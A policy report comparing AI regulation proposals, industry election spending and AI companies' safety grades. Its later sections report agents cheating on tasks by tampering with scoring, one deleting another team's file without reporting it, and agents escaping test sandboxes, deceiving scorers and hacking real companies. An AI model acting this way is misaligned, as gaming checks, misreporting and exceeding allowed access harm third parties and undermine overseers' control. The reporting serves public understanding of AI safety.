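Lawmakers can avoid discouraging open releases by exempting them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers respond, using an economic model in which a developer chooses how open to be and pays a penalty if it falls short of the legal definition of open. A more open developer loses sales revenue but gains a better reputation and lower hosting costs. Suppose the duties on closed models cost $30 million a year. A developer that earns $20 million a year more by staying closed would open its model to avoid them, while one that earns $2 billion more would stay closed. Qiu and colleagues find that developers generally prefer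 to stay closed as their models improve, so an exemption is most likely to persuade developers to open weaker models.

### California's SB 1047

The best-known fight over model-level rules began in February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports.

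Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers responsible for what others did with their models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, wanted lawmakers to regulate the misuse of AI instead of its development. More than 100 startups signed a letter making a similar case. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

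Wiener made several concessions in August. He dropped a proposed state agency and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory. He also specified that a company would not count as a developer if it spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. This protected most startups but left the original developer responsible, which Meta objected to. Limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control did meet one objection from publishers of open weights.

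SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that a small, specialized model could be just as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

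Newsom's two complaints would require different changes to the bill. If small models can be dangerous, a law should cover more models, but if large models often do harmless work, it should regulate how people use them. Wiener, quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, complained that Newsom criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz replied that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

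Newsom's doubts about regulating models by their size have proved well founded. SB 1047 would initially have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. A law can avoid this problem by regulating companies based on their size, or models based on tests of what they can do.

### Disclosure laws and the EU code

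Wiener tried again with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to be able to shut models down. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A publisher of open weights can write a framework as easily as a closed lab can, but it will hear about fewer incidents.

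The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless they charge for the models, as Qiu and colleagues note. The exemption also doesn't cover the most powerful models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

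A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

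### Money in the 2026 elections

The state laws led some of the industry's richest investors to spend on elections. Leading the Future, which began work in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

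Its main committee raised $75.1 million, almost all of it from three sources. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The application company Perplexity also donated early, according to NOTUS.

The network said in April that it had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Official filings show much less, perhaps partly because an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's report to the Federal Election Commission, *FEC Form 3X* (2026), shows that the main committee started January with $39.3 million, took in $25.2 million and paid out $13.4 million over the next three months, and ended March with $51.1 million.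 By the end of June it had $31.5 million, after transferring $20 million to its affiliates for each party (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's support. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit that opposes blocking state laws unless federal safeguards are adequate (WYSU, 2026). By November, Anthropic had given $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

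By Gage's count, super PACs that want more AI regulation outspent those that favor light regulation in congressional races, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Citation Needed puts spending by Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, at $37.3 million, more than Gage's total for that side. Stan cites a tracker that puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. These congressional totals exclude the committees that Meta set up to support candidates for state office, including the American Technology Excellence Project. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on them.

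The two networks clashed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina where it spent about $5 million. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. One of the winners was Wiener, who will take his House seat in January. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from this national swing. Local opposition to data centers also hurt some of the industry's candidates. The spending didn't protect candidates from an unfavorable election. According to Stan,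 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What Zuckerberg asked for

In the August 2026 essay that Meta published, Mark Zuckerberg proposed that frontier labs provide the government with technical staff and early versions of models still in training, so that it can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems. The government would learn about new abilities sooner than it does when it waits for a finished model. But Zuckerberg opposed a fixed review process because he thought even a one-month delay could help foreign rivals.

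His plan for biological risk relies mainly on controls outside the model. He wants governments to restrict the production and distribution of dangerous materials and to approve new treatments faster. He reasons that physical materials are easier to control than knowledge. This approach would work whichever model a criminal used, but it would do little against a cyberattack, which needs no special materials.

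Other requests would help American developers of open models. Zuckerberg wants to protect distillation and reduce restrictions on training data. He also wants to keep chip export controls, which slow foreign labs, while letting Americans use foreign open models. He told Axios that centralized control of AI worried him more than any specific risk others talk about (Axios' *Zuckerberg*).

Zuckerberg doesn't reject all duties on models themselves, since he accepts one to give the government early versions. He mainly objects to letting the government delay a release. In Gan's model, a common rule makes labs safer mostly by slowing all of them down, and Zuckerberg's proposal would give up that benefit.

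### The federal proposals

Congress moved away from Leading the Future's main goal during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have set national standards to avoid differing state rules, with more duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

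*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that existed by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests models and what is required to release one. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October.

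| Proposal | Who evaluates models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Block a dangerous model, though there are no binding federal safety standards | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Block a model, or issue an emergency order | Remain |
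| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Persuade a federal court | Overridden |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It includes civil penalties, and its sponsors describe it as a floor for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, longer than most models keep their value. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor.

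For open weights, a power to block a model is useful mainly before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

Zuckerberg's essay came out before these versions, but it conflicts with two of them. He opposes a fixed review before release, which the MONITOR Act would require for every advanced model. He also opposes any policy that slows American releases, and the SAFE AI Act could do that. The revised FRONTIER Act is closer to what he wants, although it too would let the government block a model. All three bills conflict with Leading the Future's demand for one national law.

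Safety advocates strongly criticized Anthropic's draft. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who warns that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A developer that has to buy an audit may prefer an easy one, so competition could cause the same problem among evaluators that price competition can cause among model sellers. The draft would also make a court weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. The advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model on sale.

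Hashim says the draft has better rules on security and automated AI research than the July version of FRONTIER. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Does a firm's business predict its position?

If business models explained these positions, closed labs would accept duties on developers, and companies that publish open weights would resist them. Meta seems to fit this pattern only partly. It opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU code, and it gave its models away for most of that time. But it still opposes fixed reviews now that its best model is closed, so the difficulty of monitoring open weights can't be its only reason. Meta also wants to release models quickly, as closed labs do.

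OpenAI is harder to explain. It sells closed models but opposed SB 1047 (*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, Gluck, 2024). Brockman, as an individual, became one of Leading the Future's largest donors. OpenAI also signed the EU code, and in November 2026 Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of advanced AI. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), but a company can ask for regulation in general and still oppose each bill that would bind it.

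Some makers of open models accept duties that Meta rejects. Mistral signed the EU code, and Z.ai helped write the proposed rules for testing open models before release. Those rules are voluntary, so Z.ai's work on them is weaker evidence that it accepts such duties than support for a law would be.

Anthropic is also hard to classify. It said the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53. It then drafted a bill that would make it harder for the government to block a model. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from an administration that had targeted it.

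These cases suggest that a firm's position depends more on how a rule would affect it than on whether its models are open. SB 53 required little change from Anthropic because it already had a published safety policy, whereas a regulator that can block a release could make it lose months of sales. There are too few companies to test this explanation properly, but it accounts for OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions better than the difference between open and closed models does.

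### The case for regulating uses

The same model can write a birthday poem or help decide who gets a loan, so a test before release can't cover every purpose. Application companies can also prevent some failures, such as Replit's coding agent deleting a user's database, without changing the model.

Commoditization strengthens the case for use-level rules. If models are interchangeable and only American developers have to pay for tests, customers can switch to a foreign model that hasn't undergone them. A rule that requires a hospital to check its diagnostic software applies whether the software uses Claude, Qwen or another model, so developers gain no advantage by skipping safety work. It also gives the hospital a reason to ask its suppliers for evidence.

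Use-level rules also don't depend on a threshold that better training methods can make obsolete. They can start in areas such as medicine and lending, where regulators already know how to recognize harmful mistakes.

### The case against relying on them

A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital is already breaking the law, and another rule about use is unlikely to stop him. Preventing the attack may depend on what the developer did before release. Prevention may also depend on the developer when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems during a test, as several labs' models did in 2026, because there is no customer to regulate yet. If the greatest danger comes from labs using AI to speed up their own research, rules for hospitals and banks would not address it.

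Builders are also badly placed to find some faults. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each would have to spend $100,000 to look for a hidden fault. Together they would spend $100 million repeating work that the developer could do once for $20 million. Many would skip the search, and those that found the fault in a closed model could not fix it themselves.

Support for use-level rules may also disappear when lawmakers propose them. Citation Needed, which is critical of the industry, reports that Leading the Future wants federal law to override stronger state rules on consumer protection and liability, many of which concern how companies use AI. If that description is right, some opponents of model-level rules are asking for less regulation of both models and their uses.

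Rules on models and rules on their uses suit different harms, so a law could combine them. It could require developers to test models for a few dangerous abilities before release, leave ordinary uses to the regulators who already oversee them, and exempt small developers whose models can't do serious harm.

Neither rules on models nor rules on their uses would stop an attacker who downloads an untested foreign model and runs it on a private computer. Protection would have to come from the target's defenses or from controls on the materials the attacker needs.

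## The safety records of the two kinds of firm compared

Congress has not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI, so American companies still decide for themselves how much safety work to do beyond what a few states require. If expecting models to become a commodity makes a firm careless, the firms that expect it should have worse safety records than those racing for a decisive advantage.

### Sorting the companies

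Few companies fit neatly into either group. Anthropic is the clearest example of a firm betting on a decisive prize, because its plan depends on AI that improves itself. OpenAI probably belongs in the same group, though it also has ChatGPT to fall back on. xAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok, trains its own closed frontier models, which suggests it wants to lead, but it has also competed on price.

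Nvidia, which pays for open models to sell more chips, is the clearest example of the other kind of firm. Alibaba also gives many models away, although it kept Qwen4-Max closed. Mistral publishes weights too, and its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The other companies are hard to classify. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have prepared for models to become a commodity and for them not to, and DeepSeek and Z.ai may be trailing firms that still hope to take the lead.

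### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains for the summer 2026 edition of its index. It collected public documents, test results and answers to a company survey up to June 3. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each domain, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

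The table combines grades from the Future of Life Institute with the classification above.

| Company | What it seems to expect | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Decisive prize | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Probably a decisive prize | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Doubtful | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | Doubtful | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- |
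| Z.ai | Doubtful | D- (0.88) | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | Probably a commodity | D- (0.87) | D- | C- |
| xAI | Probably a decisive prize | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Doubtful | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Probably a commodity | F (0.33) | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI have an average safety score of 2.47, compared with 0.60 for Alibaba and Mistral, as one would expect if commodity sellers do less for safety. But xAI scored about the same as the four makers of cheap open-weight models, which average 0.64. Alibaba and Z.ai also received better grades than Meta and xAI on harms that AI already causes.

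The method may favor companies that expect a decisive prize, because one of the six domains is existential safety, which concerns AI that could threaten humanity's survival. A company that doesn't expect to build such AI has little reason to plan for it. However, no company scored above D+ in this domain, and when the companies are ranked by a simple average of the other five grades, the only change is that Alibaba moves slightly ahead of Z.ai.

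eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also reflect governance and transparency, so they don't establish how safely any particular model behaves. A company could improve its grade by publishing more about work it already does. The June cutoff excludes Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3, Moonshot's removal of hacking data and the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic.

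### Frameworks and promises

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one by June. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish model weights, had not published a full one.

The law may explain this difference just as well as the companies' expectations do. The five companies with frameworks all belong to American groups, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish one. The institute says the three Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Mistral has less of an excuse because it signed the EU's code of practice.

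A company with a safety framework won't necessarily stop when it finds a danger. xAI has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta got better grades, but they have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this voluntary system as eroding before governments have replaced it. This is strong evidence that racing weakens safety commitments, but since Mistral made fewer promises, it doesn't show that these companies are less careful than Mistral.

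### Testing before release

For risk assessment, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The four makers of cheap open-weight models each received an F. OpenAI came first because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. xAI provided no data on whether its models could carry out AI research, the ability that matters most if AI begins to improve itself.

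Government testing separates the two groups less clearly. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may provide versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also went through government tests before the company released its weights.

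In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). By August the White House had a framework for vetting models but no plans to publish it, and companies could choose whether to take part (for the reaction, see Forlini, *‘Baffling’*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't use these reviews to compare companies.

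### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker covers what models do, not what their developers publish. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

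Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
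| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This fits the idea that companies that expect models to become a commodity take less care. But the two worst models were closed models from companies competing at the frontier.

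Google's results are the strongest evidence that a firm's expectations don't fully explain its safety record. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon differ by 54.8 percentage points, a larger gap than the one between the best OpenAI model and Grok 4.7. Anthropic's rate also fell by 10 points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and nothing suggests that the company changed its mind about the decisive prize in that time.

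Price might explain part of Google's gap, since its Flash models are its faster, cheaper ones. A company could take less care with the models it sells as commodities, whatever it expects of the industry. But OpenAI's Sol is also a cheaper model and cheated almost as rarely as Astra, so a low price doesn't have to mean worse behavior.

The small differences in the table are uncertain; for Opus 5.5, for example, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in text an agent reads, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was among the worst.

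Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did badly, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

A low score also doesn't mean that a model never cheats elsewhere. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the British government's testers found cheating in all of their capability evaluations. A model that cheats by exploiting the test instead of solving the problem can look more capable than it is.

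### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They were taking a hacking test and were trying to deceive its automatic scorer. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

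Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the British government's testers found further cases involving both companies' models, though they had not instructed the models to stay off the internet. The testers were unsure when the models realized their actions were real.

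Other companies had similar failures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Morris's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* lists Moonshot among the companies whose agents escaped their intended limits.

These cases show that companies with relatively good grades can still fail to contain their models. They can't be used to judge which company is most careless, because a company that runs dangerous tests more often has more chances for something to go wrong, and because researchers may switch off a model's safeguards during a test to find out what it can do.

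Suppose one lab runs 10,000 hacking tests and has four break-ins, while another runs 100 and has none. The first lab's rate is 0.04%. Even if the second lab's true rate were 3%, it would have about a 5% chance of seeing no break-ins in 100 tests. Companies have published incidents but not the number of tests behind them, so nobody can compare their rates. A company that monitors its tests poorly may also have break-ins it doesn't know about.

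### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and a group of AI companies signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the participants as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

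The accord commits the companies to four layers of safety controls, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. It is voluntary and has no penalties or timeline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

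*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. The accord fits the position Zuckerberg took in his August essay, since it doesn't let the government delay a release. He told reporters that the accord was only a start.

Whether a company signed the accord is weak evidence of how careful it is about safety, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise. The cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it. But Microsoft had agreed to government testing in May, and xAI signed the accord after receiving an F in July.

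### What else could explain the difference

The frontier labs may have earned better grades because of who founded them. Someone who believes that AI will become enormously powerful has reason both to fear it and to want to build it first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Their belief in powerful AI could explain both the company's ambition and its caution, in which case the hope of a prize did not cause the caution. But concern about safety isn't enough to produce a good record, since xAI lacks one even though Musk warned about AI for years before founding it.

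Money could also matter, since a startup selling tokens near cost has less to spend on testing than Anthropic. This may explain part of the gap between the labs and DeepSeek, but it can't explain Meta's score, which is half of Anthropic's even though Meta earns more than seven times as much.

A company with a better safety record can also still have more dangerous models than a rival, because more capable models can do more harm. Suppose a frontier model could cause 100 units of harm without safeguards, and its developer prevents 90% of it. A weaker model could cause 10 units, and its developer prevents 20%. The first developer has done far more for safety, but its model still causes 10 units of harm, while the weaker model causes 8. The comparison would change if the weaker model were open-weight and caught up with the frontier model a few months later.

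With only nine companies in the index, the result also depends on how the doubtful cases are classified. The four makers of cheap open-weight models rank fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth. Only four of the 126 ways to place four companies among nine ranks put the group this low or lower, so chance would produce such a result about 3% of the time. If DeepSeek and Z.ai are instead followers hoping for the prize, only Alibaba and Mistral remain in the group, and chance would place two companies as low as sixth and ninth 11% of the time.

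In this small sample, whether a company gives away its best models predicts its safety grade better than whether it seems to expect models to become a commodity. A company may publish weights for reasons unrelated to its view of the market, such as being behind its competitors.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would first classify companies, using evidence such as how much computing power they devote to automating research, and only then look at their safety records. It would compare companies that have similar models, similar income and the same legal duties. Testers would need to give each model the same tasks, with the safeguards that customers get. They would also need to know each company's safety budget and how much time it allowed for testing.

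Following one company as its expectations change would remove some of the other differences between firms. Meta is the closest example. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, Meta produced a closed model near the frontier and its grade rose from D to D+, while xAI's fell from D to F. But Meta was also preparing for new laws and had replaced the head of its AI work, so the change in strategy may not have caused the improvement.

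A sudden fall in prices would be a better test of whether thin margins harm safety. If a free model halved a company's revenue from programming tools but did not affect its other products, researchers could check whether the company cut testing for programming tools more than for the rest. They would need the company's internal budgets for the months before and after, which no AI company publishes.
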